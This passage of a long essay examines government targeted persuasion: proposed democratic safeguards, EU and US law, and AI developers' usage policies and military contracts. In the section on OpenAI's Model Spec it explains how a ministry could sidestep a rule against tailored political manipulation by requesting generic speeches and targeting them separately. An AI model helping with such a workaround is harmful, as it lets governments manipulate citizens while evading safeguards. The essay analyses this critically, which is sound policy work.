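### Andrić and Kasirzadeh's proposal

Andrić and Kasirzadeh ask what would make targeted government advertising compatible with democracy. Following the political theorist Annabelle Lever, they say a democracy lets citizens take an informed part in decisions, protects their rights, and treats them as free and equal. They argue that the British campaigns described earlier fall short on all three.

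They call the first difficulty the Transparency Problem. The British government had never published a full list of its targeted campaigns, and outsiders learned about many of them from contractors' entries for industry awards. According to Ben Collier, who led the research on these campaigns, the government would not release its targeting data even when asked. Citizens also can't easily tell whether a campaign worked, since there are no sales to count. When software chooses the audience, nobody may be able to explain why a particular person saw an advert.

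The Privacy Problem concerns consent. People who gave information to a public service didn't agree to have it used in advertising, and combining two sets of data can reveal things they never agreed to share. Andrić and Kasirzadeh think this may also make people censor themselves. A smoker who sees a warning poster in a clinic knows why it applies to her. But someone who hears a fire-safety message at home after buying candles learns that the government has picked her out, and she may be more careful about what she buys or searches for next.

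One proposal is to ask people for informed consent again. This works for optional data such as shopping records, but less well for records people had to provide, because a parent may agree to anything on a form if she thinks her child's appointment depends on it. For her to have a real choice, the ministry would have to give her the same service if she said no.

The Equality Problem begins with biased data. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, their records will make the residents look more criminal, and a campaign based on those records will treat them as if they were. Software can also sort people into groups, such as dog owners or gamers, and single them out because of a meaningless correlation. Even accurate targeting gives the government more knowledge of its citizens, and so more power over them.

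Andrić and Kasirzadeh borrow five requirements from a framework by Theresa Züger and Hadi Asghari for AI that serves the public interest. Neither pair designed them to catch manipulation, so it is worth trying them on the ministry's late-night text, which told an anxious mother to picture her son on a ventilator:

| Requirement | What the government must do | Would it stop the late-night text? |
|---|---|---|
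| Public justification | Disclose the adverts, audience and results, and explain why targeting is better than the alternatives | Probably, if it had to disclose the timing |
| Equality | Avoid discrimination, spurious groups and new imbalances of power | Only if singling out anxious people counts as unfair treatment |
| Deliberation or co-design | Involve the people the campaign will affect | Probably, if worried parents took part |
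| Technical safeguards | Use accurate, secure data, with informed consent | Only if the mother refused to let the ministry use her chats |
| Openness to validation | Let others examine the system and the decisions behind it | It would expose the text but not forbid it |

Their example of co-design is a 2021 Police Scotland campaign against violence in deprived parts of Glasgow and Dundee. The designers interviewed people who had escaped a life of violence, made a short film based on what they said, and had them check that it was realistic. In three months, almost 500 people in the target audience asked the Scottish Violence Reduction Unit for help. The audience evidently found the film useful, though these requests don't show that violence fell. Andrić and Kasirzadeh report no complaints of stigma like those about the chicken boxes.

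They don't trust governments to apply the requirements to themselves. Officials might only pretend to comply, and many lack the technical or ethical knowledge to apply the requirements well. An insider described one British counter-radicalisation campaign as "throwing things at a wall to see what sticks". A Foreign Office employee said that such campaigns often go ahead to show that something is being done, despite evidence that they are ineffective or even harmful.

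Andrić and Kasirzadeh therefore propose an independent, non-governmental body of experts from several disciplines. It would oversee how campaigns are designed and run, check them against the five requirements and train officials. They don't settle who would appoint its members or whether it could stop a campaign, so a government could fill the body with friends or ignore its advice. Requiring opposition votes for appointments, giving members fixed terms and letting the body suspend campaigns would make it harder for a government to control or ignore.

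#### Would this prevent manipulation?

Andrić and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that targeted advertising can manipulate people by exploiting their weaknesses, but they leave that problem to others to examine less familiar ones. Their requirements still help to limit this manipulation. If manipulation has to be hidden, as Susser and colleagues argue, then publishing the adverts and how they were targeted would remove much of it. Publication would also lead officials to drop some messages rather than explain them.

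But the public can accept a manipulative message after it is published if its recipients are unpopular. A panel of parents whose children are fully vaccinated might even help write the text about Lena. The five requirements don't cover whether a message gives its recipient a reason that bears on her decision. The experts would need to ask this, and they should also apply the publicity test.

### Four rules and some hard cases

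The arguments so far support four rules for a government that wants to influence its citizens:

- Give people reasons that bear on their choice, and use emotion only to draw attention to facts they might otherwise miss.
- Publish every version of a message, with the rule for choosing who receives it.
- Let an independent body examine any campaign and stop it.
- On the government's own record, its disputed policies and its critics, explain and answer openly, but don't use private records to find out whom to persuade or how.

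#### Agreed aims and contested policy

The rules are easiest to follow when nearly everyone shares the aim. Almost all parents, including those who refuse the vaccine, want their child to avoid measles, so a ministry that tells them how to prevent it is helping them do what they already want.

People can agree on an aim and still disagree about the policy. Most of the Dutch senators who voted against the organ-donation law, for example, presumably did not object to transplants. A ministry can tell parents that the vaccine prevents measles, since that is a fact, but whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children is a political question. The ministry may publish its case for such a law and reply to objections, but it should not search the vaccination register for wavering parents and send each one the argument most likely to persuade them.

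Officials will be tempted to describe their own policies as agreed aims. Brettschneider's discussion of affirmative action suggests a test for this. A policy is contested if opponents could accept the government's basic values and the known facts and still reject it.

#### Before an election

Suppose that a month before an election, the tax office writes to each household that gained from the latest budget to say by how much, for example "You are £412 a year better off." Every figure is correct, and most people would like to know theirs, but the office does not write to the households that lost money.

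No single letter is manipulative, but the tax office has used compulsory records to give millions of voters a one-sided picture of the government. It could fix this by writing to every household, including those who lose out, or by waiting until after the vote. Delay would be wrong for a flood warning or a vaccination appointment, but few people need to know about a tax cut that week.

The German judges held that neutrality between parties matters all year, because voters form their opinions continuously. They left open whether a campaign period calls for stricter rules. A good practical reason for stricter rules is that critics have less time during a campaign to discover and answer a misleading message. In 2022, with one judge dissenting, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against Angela Merkel over remarks she had made as chancellor about a party. The judges also objected to her posting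 the remarks on government websites, a resource her opponents did not have.

#### Emergencies

An emergency leaves less time for consultation, and a government should not convene a panel of residents while a river is rising. It can prepare and publish its standard warnings in advance, act when the emergency comes, and let the independent body review the messages afterwards.

A government can also give an order, which advertisers can't. Raz's account of authority fits a flood well, because officials can see the whole river and a household can't. An order such as "Leave now, the road closes at six" doesn't require anyone to feel a particular emotion, and people can complain about it later. Exaggerating the danger to frighten them out of their homes is less honest. It is probably also less safe, because if the water never comes, they may ignore the next warning.

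A lie could sometimes save lives, for example if residents had ignored every true warning and officials had no way to move them. But officials should have to admit the lie soon afterwards and show that honest methods had failed. Otherwise, a government could declare an emergency whenever it found persuasion difficult.

Andrić and Kasirzadeh leave open whether governments may use targeted adverts for national security when they can't be transparent. A partial answer is to let the independent body see the secret material. Citizens would still lose the chance to judge it for themselves, so secrecy should be allowed only for campaigns that would fail if made public. The government should then publish those campaigns once the danger has passed.

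#### Foreign audiences

A government can't corrupt its own mandate by misleading foreigners, since they don't vote for it. That may be a reason to allow it more freedom abroad than at home, but foreigners also have less protection, because they can't vote it out and its judges and journalists may take little interest in them. In Schmidt's terms, its power over them is alien control almost by definition. Refugees who saw the Home Office's adverts against crossing the Channel, for example, had no say in British policy, but Britain could detain them if they came.

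A government can also damage another country's democracy. For example, if it secretly changes how the French judge their president, it interferes with their control over their own state, regardless of who benefits.

A government can still speak openly to foreigners. People living under censorship may learn more about their rulers from an honest foreign broadcaster than from anyone at home, which helps them hold those rulers to account. But naming the source does not by itself make a message legitimate. *Telling propaganda from legitimate political persuasion* cites as an example of propaganda a 2020 Facebook campaign in which China's English-language state media praised the government's openness about pandemic data. Readers who knew who was behind the posts might still have struggled to check the claim. A government planning a campaign abroad could ask whether it would accept its own citizens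 receiving the same campaign, run in the same way, from a rival.

#### War

War changes what a government may do to enemy soldiers. An army may already shoot at them, so it is hard to object to misleading them about where it will attack, especially if fewer people die as a result. But it should not falsely promise safety to soldiers who surrender. If soldiers accept such an offer and are then killed, others are unlikely to believe the next one, and both sides will keep fighting when they could have stopped.

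The same reasoning doesn't extend to civilians, whom an army may not attack. A true warning to leave a town before a battle may save their lives, but a false one, sent to fill the roads with families so that enemy tanks can't pass, uses those families as obstacles. The secret American posts against the Sinovac vaccine were even harder to justify, because they endangered the health of civilians in countries the United States wasn't at war with.

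Personal data makes it easier to use civilians in war. An army with a list of names could use a model to write to thousands of soldiers' mothers in a day. It might defensibly send them a signed, accurate account of how badly the war is going and how their sons could surrender safely. But if, to break morale at home, it falsely told each mother that her son was dead, it would be attacking people who are not fighting, and the message would be just as cruel even if it shortened the war.

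## What does the law forbid?

No law in the European Union or the United States bans government messages just for being exploitative. Instead, separate rules apply when the sender uses an AI system likely to cause serious harm, uses personal data it had no right to use, tries to sway a vote or a bill, or hides its identity. A ministry that avoids all four can legally put a lot of unpleasant pressure on people.

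### The AI Act's two bans

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains two bans on harmful influence in its Article 5. Both have applied since February 2025 and remain in force in late 2026. The EU also has a code of practice for model developers, but the bans cover anyone who uses an AI system, including a ministry. They have these conditions:

| Condition | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b) |
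|---|---|---|
| Means | An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | An AI system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | It materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | It materially distorts behaviour, or aims to |
| Decision | People decide something they would not otherwise have decided | No separate condition |
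| Harm | It causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The same |

A message falls under the ban only if it meets all the conditions for manipulation, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator.

The Act's ban applies only if an AI system does the influencing. A chatbot that frightens parents meets this condition, and software that writes, selects and sends texts by itself probably does too. The Act does not cover an official who writes the same words without AI. If a model drafts a letter and an official decides to send it, it is less clear whether the ban applies.

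The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the bans, but they don't bind the courts. The European Audiovisual Observatory highlights their example of a subliminal technique, in which images flash past in a video too quickly for viewers to notice. Few ministries are likely to use this technique. "Manipulative" is harder to apply because the Act doesn't define it, so a court would have to choose among much the same accounts of manipulation as philosophers do. The guidelines do settle one question that philosophers dispute, whether manipulation requires intent, because they cover systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. The overnight software that shamed mothers about the other nursery parents could therefore meet this condition.

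Distortion requires more than a change in behaviour. A mother who takes her son to the clinic after reading a bus timetable has changed her behaviour, but she is better informed. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines require only a plausible or reasonably likely link between the technique and a potential distortion of behaviour. A regulator therefore does not need to prove that a particular parent would have decided differently, which is almost impossible when a campaign sways one parent in a hundred.

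Most government messages fall outside the ban because they don't meet the harm condition. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time, but it has to be significant. According to Recital 29 of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is broader than the ban on manipulation in one way, because it doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. But it covers only a short list of vulnerabilities, which doesn't include distrust of the state or ordinary anxiety, although an anxiety disorder might count as a disability. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can feel it, and the same reasoning would probably exclude grief. A campaign that singled out the recently bereaved would then be banned only if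 it met the conditions for manipulation.

Poverty, migration status and membership of an ethnic or religious minority can all count as a social or economic situation. This matters for the Home Office's adverts to refugees in France and Belgium, because the Act also covers AI users outside the EU if people in the EU receive their system's output. A British chatbot that exploited the fears of migrants in Calais could meet the vulnerability condition. It would still be lawful unless it was likely to do them significant harm, and Britain would argue that it protected them by keeping them out of small boats.

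eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover. A ministry has no turnover, and each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies.

#### The exemption for armies and security services

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption applies regardless of who uses the system, so a private contractor that runs an influence operation for an army is exempt too. The system that US special operations forces want to buy would be outside the Act even if they used it on Europeans.

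Police work and ordinary public security are not exempt, and eucrim reports that the guidelines interpret the exclusions narrowly. An interior ministry could still try to describe a chatbot campaign against extremism as national security. If it also used the chatbot to answer questions about passports, the Act would apply to that use.

### The Commission's adverts for its own bill

Data protection law can cover messages that the AI Act doesn't, and the Commission has already been found in breach of it. In 2023 the Commission bought adverts on X to win support in the Netherlands for a proposed law against child sexual abuse material online. Opponents called the proposal "chat control" because they feared it would let authorities read encrypted messages.

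The European Commission told X not to show its adverts about a child sexual abuse bill to people interested in certain keywords, including "brexit", "Christian", Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Alternative für Deutschland. The Vienna privacy group noyb concluded that the Commission wanted to reach liberal and left-wing users and avoid conservative ones. European law gives special protection to data about political opinions, and the Commission had no explicit consent to use it. Noyb complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions (Jones, 2023, *EU Commission faces complaint over microtargeted adverts on child sexual abuse bill*).

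noyb's *C073-01 European Commission* dates the complaint to 16 November 2023, a preliminary finding against the Commission to October 2024 and the decision to 13 December 2024. The supervisor held that the Commission was responsible for the targeting, even though X carried it out, and had no legal basis for it. He reprimanded the Commission but did not fine it, because it had already stopped the practice. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024), described the adverts as a campaign "to raise awareness" of the proposal.

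The decision was about the data, not the content of the adverts, so the Commission could have shown the same adverts to every Dutch user of X without breaking this rule. The ruling took 13 months, and the campaign was over by then. The ruling also did not end the practice elsewhere. Agence Europe's *Nine civil society organisations urge European Commission to open a new investigation* describes a 2025 complaint about X, based on research that found public institutions among the advertisers that had apparently used sensitive data to target people.

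### When an official message becomes a political advert

The European Union has a law for cases like this, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which governs political advertising. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

A message can be political advertising because a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a member of a government, is behind it. It can also be political advertising because it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, how people vote, or the making of a law or regulation. Official information from a public authority or a minister is exempt unless it is liable and designed to have that kind of influence, so a press release that explains a new bill is normally exempt. To judge whether a message is designed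 to influence, a regulator considers factors such as its wording, timing and audience, and can't rely only on its actual effect.

The Commission's adverts on X would probably count as political today, because they promoted a bill and the Commission selected their audience by political views. Online political advertisers may use personal data to target people only if they collected the data from those people and have their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may not profile anyone using sensitive data such as religion, health or political opinion, even with consent. They must also disclose which groups they targeted, why, and whether they used AI to do it.

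These rules would partly cover the pre-election letter that told households how much they had gained from the budget. A tax office in the EU that sent it only to households that had gained, a month before a vote, would have trouble calling it neutral information. If the office bought online adverts aimed at those households, it would need their consent. But the limits on targeting apply only online, and the labelling rules apply to advertising services, not to work a public body does for itself. Almost none of the regulation would therefore apply to a tax office that printed and posted its own letters.

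The EU regulation also doesn't cover a vaccination campaign unless the campaign argues for a law. It therefore requires a political party to explain why it chose its audience, but not a health ministry that sorts parents by their fears.

### Covert propaganda in the United States

Since 1951, Congress has forbidden agencies to use federal funds for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" that it hasn't authorised. According to Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, applies the ban to purely partisan material, self-praise, and messages that hide the agency's role.

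GAO is lenient about the first two but stricter about hidden sources. In *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency—Application of a Publicity or Propaganda Provision* (2019), it allowed a tweet from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that named a political party and noted that the party's senators had failed to block a confirmation, because the tweet was still connected to official business.

The clearest example is GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015). In 2014 the EPA was promoting a disputed rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects. It used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many people's social media accounts at once. The EPA wrote the message, "Clean water is important to me. I support EPA's efforts to protect it." On 29 September it went out from 980 accounts with about 1.8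 million friends and followers in total.

The 980 supporters knew that the EPA had written the message, because the agency's name was on the sign-up page. Their friends didn't know, and the message looked to them like the supporter's own opinion. GAO ruled that this was covert propaganda. In EPA (2016), the agency replied that supporters were not mere conduits, because they could edit the message or refuse to post it. GAO had already answered that a supporter's agreement did not show readers who had written the message. GAO did not object to another EPA campaign with ready-made tweets, because each tweet ended with the agency's account name.

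The "Eastside Mothers" text would break this rule if an American agency sent it. But the rule has two weaknesses. GAO had earlier cleared the Defense Department, which gave talking points and arranged trips for retired officers who then appeared on television as independent analysts, because the department had not hired them to deliver a particular message. The Justice Department also reads the ban more narrowly than GAO. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* says a message must be propaganda in the ordinary sense as well as misleading about its origin, which lets agencies conceal that they are the source of purely factual material.

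A related provision bars agencies from urging the public to lobby Congress about pending bills. The EPA violated it when a blog post about surfing and beer linked to two pages that asked readers to contact Congress. But a health department could legally collect signatures for a letter to the president supporting his health reform, since the letter didn't ask anyone to contact Congress.

According to Protect Democracy, officials who knowingly spend beyond their legal authority can face suspension or dismissal, as well as a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison. GAO told the EPA to work out what the campaign cost and report the violation.

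The ban is also temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing it. The current version is section 718 of a spending law for 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) extends that law's conditions to 11 December 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections* confirms that the extension became law. Congress has renewed the ban for 75 years and will need to do so again within days.

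#### Messages meant for foreigners

Other American laws separate audiences at home from audiences abroad. The Defense Department has its own ban on propaganda within the United States, which is presumably why the special operations command says it doesn't target Americans. The State Department may not spend money to influence American public opinion either. Under a change Congress made in the defence law for 2013, however, the department may let Americans see material it made for foreigners. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, Massie (2025) proposed reversing that change.

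None of these laws protects people in other countries. The Defense Department's secret posts against the Sinovac vaccine, which were aimed at foreign audiences, would have been a plain case of covert propaganda if they had been aimed at Americans.

### Freedom of thought

Human rights law comes closest to forbidding manipulation itself. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most countries have joined, protects freedom of thought. Under the treaty, governments may restrict speech for reasons such as public safety but may never interfere with what a person thinks.

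In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, gave the General Assembly a report on what this right should mean. He argued that it includes freedom from having one's thoughts impermissibly altered, and he offered four factors for telling when influence amounts to impermissible manipulation:

- whether the person consented to the influence, at least implicitly
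- whether the influence was concealed, or a reasonable person would have noticed it
- whether the influencer had much more power than the person
- whether it harmed the person

The factors don't depend on which technology the government used or whether anyone was voting, and harm is only one of them. They are also rather vague. A government nearly always has more power than a citizen, so the factor about unequal power counts against nearly every official message to some extent. The report is advisory, so courts don't have to follow it.

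### The text about Lena

Two of the ministry's messages to parents who cannot reach a clinic show what the rules leave out. One is about the free bus, and the other makes Lena's mother feel guilty. In this example, a model wrote both messages, every statement in them is true, and both carry the ministry's name.

| Rule | Bus message | Guilt over Lena |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | Lawful | Probably lawful, because significant harm is unlikely |
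| AI Act, vulnerabilities | Lawful | Probably lawful, for the same reason |
| EU data protection law | Lawful if the ministry may use the register for reminders | Doubtful, because it reveals classmates' health data |
| Regulation 2024/900 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| US propaganda ban | Lawful | Lawful |
| UN factors | Acceptable | Doubtful on consent and power |

The bus message is legal. The text about Lena has one legal problem. By telling her mother that every classmate has had the vaccine, the ministry reveals health information about each of those children. It could fix this by writing "nearly every child in your town". The message would then be legal, even though it would be just as unkind and would still use guilt to persuade her.

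The late-night text to anxious parents is more likely to be illegal, because the ministry timed it using what a mother had told a chatbot, probably without permission to use her chats that way. Here too, data protection law would penalize the use of the data. Texting every parent in the country at eleven at night would require much less data and frighten many more people.

The AI Act is the only binding rule here that addresses manipulation directly, and its harm condition excludes influence that benefits people. A vaccination protects Lena, and although her mother may feel wretched for an evening, that is unlikely to count as significant harm. The Act also covers harm to groups, but it isn't clear whether such small harms to ten thousand mothers would add up to a significant one. The philosophers' cases suggest that people who resent a trick that benefited them have a moral complaint, but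 they would struggle to find a legal one.

They might not even know they had grounds to complain. Outsiders could find out which keywords the Commission had chosen on X, but a mother who gets a text from the ministry has no reason to suspect that the family next door got a friendlier one.

Lawmakers would find it hard to close this gap with another ban. A law against guilt or fear in official messages could also stop an honest film about a child who died of measles, and judges would have to rule on the tone of leaflets. Lawmakers could more easily extend the disclosure rules for political adverts to all official messages that use personal data. The ministry could still send the text about Lena, but it would have to publish which parents it had chosen to receive it and why.

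## What do AI developers allow governments to do?

A ministry that writes its messages with a commercial language model has to follow the developer's rules as well as the law. Developers publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with their models, and some also publish the behaviour they try to train into them. Developers can forbid legal messages and cut off a customer without going to court. Both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, allow for exceptions for governments.

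### The general rules

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy's rule against deceptive campaigns covers nearly every technique the hidden operations used. Customers may not invent people, media outlets or organisations to mislead an audience about who is speaking or how many people agree. They may not "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of content meant to influence the public or officials, which rules out the "Eastside Mothers" text. They also may not build or sell tools for such campaigns, so the company behind the Malaysian election platform broke the rule just by developing it.

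Anthropic also forbids seeding the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on with content that misrepresents its origin. The U.S. Special Operations Command wanted software that would produce citable sources for friendly arguments. Under this rule, it could produce them only if readers could tell where they came from.

Messages that carry the ministry's own name fall under a different rule. Anthropic bans products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The wording is close to the AI Act's but doesn't require that someone suffer significant harm, so it could ban the text about Lena, which the Act probably allows. Like the Act, the policy doesn't define "manipulative".

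Two other rules fit the ministry's worst messages better. Customers may not use Claude to shame or intimidate people, which rules out the overnight message telling mothers that other parents would blame them for an outbreak. They also may not use it to infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A ministry that used a mother's chats to work out when she was most anxious would be inferring her emotions, though it would probably claim that vaccination was a medical reason.

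OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter and in some ways broader. Customers may not use the services "to manipulate or deceive people" or "to exploit people's vulnerabilities". They also may not classify individuals by social behaviour or personal traits, including by profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes.

Read literally, the ban on classifying people applies even before the ministry writes any messages. If the ministry had a model label each parent as fearful or distrustful, it would be classifying parents by their traits, even if it only wanted to send each one the right leaflet. It could probably avoid this by studying anonymous survey answers to learn why parents hesitate, then letting each parent choose what to read. The information would be somewhat less precisely targeted, but the ministry would not have the list of anxious mothers that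 made the late-night text possible.

### Political messages

Anthropic used to ban all lobbying and campaign content. In its *Usage policy update* (August 2025), the company said users had complained that the ban also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025, it would prohibit only uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved "voter and campaign targeting".

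The current policy still bans deception in politics, including false claims about candidates and messages to voters that conceal that they are automated. But it doesn't mention voter targeting. A government could send honest, signed appeals for its immigration bill, with one version for young renters and another for pensioners, without breaking any specific rule. The ban on monitoring people's communications or online activity without their consent would limit how the government chose the recipients.

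OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the American midterm elections, repeats that nobody may use the company's products to create or distribute campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, customers may not produce "individualized or segmented campaign messages for distribution", even if a person checks each one, or have a model decide which voter should get which message. They also may not run a campaign chatbot for the public. Campaign staff may use the models to summarise polls or to draft a speech that a person will give. OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

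A ministry promoting its own immigration bill may fall outside the definition, because it is not supporting a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. OpenAI also bans lobbying, but that word usually refers to pressing lawmakers rather than citizens. The tax office's "You are £412 a year better off" letter is harder to classify, because OpenAI counts implied advocacy, and a court or an OpenAI reviewer might see the letter as support for the governing party.

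OpenAI's rule for the models themselves covers more. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups" (OpenAI, 2025). In the version of 27 October 2025, this rule has "root" authority, the highest of five levels. Customers who build services on a model can change many of its defaults, such as its tone, but neither they nor OpenAI's own system messages can override a root rule.

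In OpenAI's examples of the rule, the model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech is for everybody. It should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use the economic anxieties of young British adults to stir up anti-government feeling. Those requests plainly exploit a weakness. But OpenAI also rules out a letter aimed at convincing 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, which involves no stated fear or insecurity. In effect, the company treats tailoring a political argument to a demographic group as manipulation, which none of the philosophers' definitions does. OpenAI calls this a cautious approach to models that are getting better at persuasion.

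The rule also restricts people who want to be persuaded. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says which candidate he prefers and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to give him general arguments for the other candidate and information on the issues he mentioned, but not a pitch tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. This is a fair reason, since a model can't check who is typing, but the father loses the tailored argument that a well-informed friend could offer him.

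A ministry could evade the rule without lying to the model. It could ask for 12 general speeches, each on a different theme such as rents, pensions or crime, without mentioning an audience, and then use ordinary software to send each household the one its records suggest. OpenAI accepts that misuse like spam and scams is hard to prevent through a model's behaviour because it depends on what people do with the text afterwards. The same is true of these speeches.

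The rules apply roughly as follows to a customer with no special contract. These are interpretations of the companies' public wording, and either company might decide differently.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bus times for parents far from a clinic | Allowed | Allowed |
| Guilt over Lena | Doubtful, under the bans on shaming and manipulation | Doubtful, under the bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities |
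| Late-night warning timed from a mother's chats | Probably banned | Banned |
| "Eastside Mothers" | Banned | Banned |
| Signed letters for an immigration bill, in versions for different age groups | No specific ban | Against the Model Spec |
| Secret posts abroad against a rival's vaccine | Banned | Banned |

### Persuasion as a dangerous capability

A developer can also test how persuasive or manipulative a model is before releasing it. Until April 2025, OpenAI counted persuasion among the severe risks in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company measures such risks and what safeguards they trigger. OpenAI then removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle it through the Model Spec, a ban on campaigning and investigations of misuse.

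There is a reasonable case for relying on campaign bans and investigations, because the harm depends largely on who uses a persuasive model and for what. But these measures work only after release, and only on customers the company can watch. Testing before release could show that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one while the company still has time to add safeguards.

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also requires signatories to assess four named systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code.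 Meta refused, and xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this requirement.

These thresholds are for very large-scale damage. A model far below them could still write the late-night text, so the thresholds can't replace rules about what customers may do.

### Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic has had a special clause for governments since 2024. The current wording allows contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges that the contract's restrictions and the available safeguards are enough to limit the harm.

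In June 2024, Anthropic announced its first exceptions, such as letting selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence, including to identify covert influence campaigns. It said its other restrictions, including those on disinformation campaigns, would remain. That commitment is useful, but it isn't in the policy's exceptions clause, and the policy doesn't list any rule that Anthropic may never relax for a government.

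Critics object that these contracts are not public. Anyone can read the rule against concealing sponsorship, but neither a government's citizens nor the foreign readers of its messages can find out whether it negotiated an exception. Secrecy is somewhat justified where a contract would reveal how an intelligence agency works, and a tailored contract could also be stricter than the general policy. But Anthropic could publish which of its rules it has relaxed without naming the agency or the operation.

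OpenAI requires its own review and approval before anyone uses its models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. It may also grant particular partners exceptions to its usage policies. OpenAI sets out how it decides in its Principles for National Security Partnerships, which favour uses that benefit people and strengthen democratic government. It will not support:

- mass domestic surveillance
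- high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, without appropriate human judgement
- uses that evade the law, oversight or accountability

This list doesn't include influence operations, and the principles don't rule out intelligence work or offensive military operations in general. A reviewer could still reject the special operations command's system, arguing that software for suppressing dissenting arguments doesn't strengthen democracy. Another might approve it as a defence against Russian and Chinese campaigns.

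OpenAI's Model Spec sets out "red-line principles" that apply to every deployment of the company's models. In them, OpenAI says it will not allow "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or the undermining of human autonomy. This is the clearest promise about persuasion that either company has made. But OpenAI didn't repeat it in the list of uses it won't support for national security customers, who are among the most likely to ask for help with influence operations. If OpenAI approved an influence campaign under that list, an outsider would have trouble telling whether it had broken the Model Spec.

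OpenAI compares its process to common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent that clarifies the principles. But courts publish their judgments, while OpenAI promises only to share its precedents within the company.

The principles also work better for audiences at home than abroad. OpenAI says that hard tradeoffs, such as intrusions on privacy, should be left to governments that are "accountable to their publics" and respect the rule of law. That accountability is a good reason to defer to an elected health ministry about its own citizens, but a much weaker one about foreigners, who can't vote the government out.

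### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, a dispute over such terms became public between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Intercept (2026) reports that Anthropic said contract talks collapsed because it could not get bans on killer robots and domestic spying into the contract. President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's tools within six months.

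The government also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars companies that do business with the military from working with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the department had no authority to do this and said it would go to court, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Military Will Not Use Tech for Surveillance or Weaponry*. According to press reports, the military was still using Claude in combat operations in Iran at the time.

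OpenAI then reached its own deal, which it describes in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), dated 28 February and updated on 2 March. The central term lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It argues that it can enforce them because the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI controls the safety software around them, and its own security-cleared staff are involved. It also told the government that Anthropic should not have been designated a supply chain risk.

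The dispute was not about persuasion. Anthropic held out for limits on surveillance and weapons, and none of OpenAI's red lines mentions influence operations.

"All lawful purposes" is a weak limit where foreign audiences are concerned, because the American propaganda ban doesn't protect them. Another campaign like the secret posts against the Sinovac vaccine might well count as lawful. The March update excludes the department's intelligence agencies unless they sign a new agreement, but this exclusion doesn't cover the special operations command, which is not an intelligence agency.

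OpenAI could still stop such a campaign. It kept control of its safety software and did not agree to supply models without safety training. It later said its national security principles cover this contract too. But the terms it has published don't require it to refuse.

### Do the rules hold?

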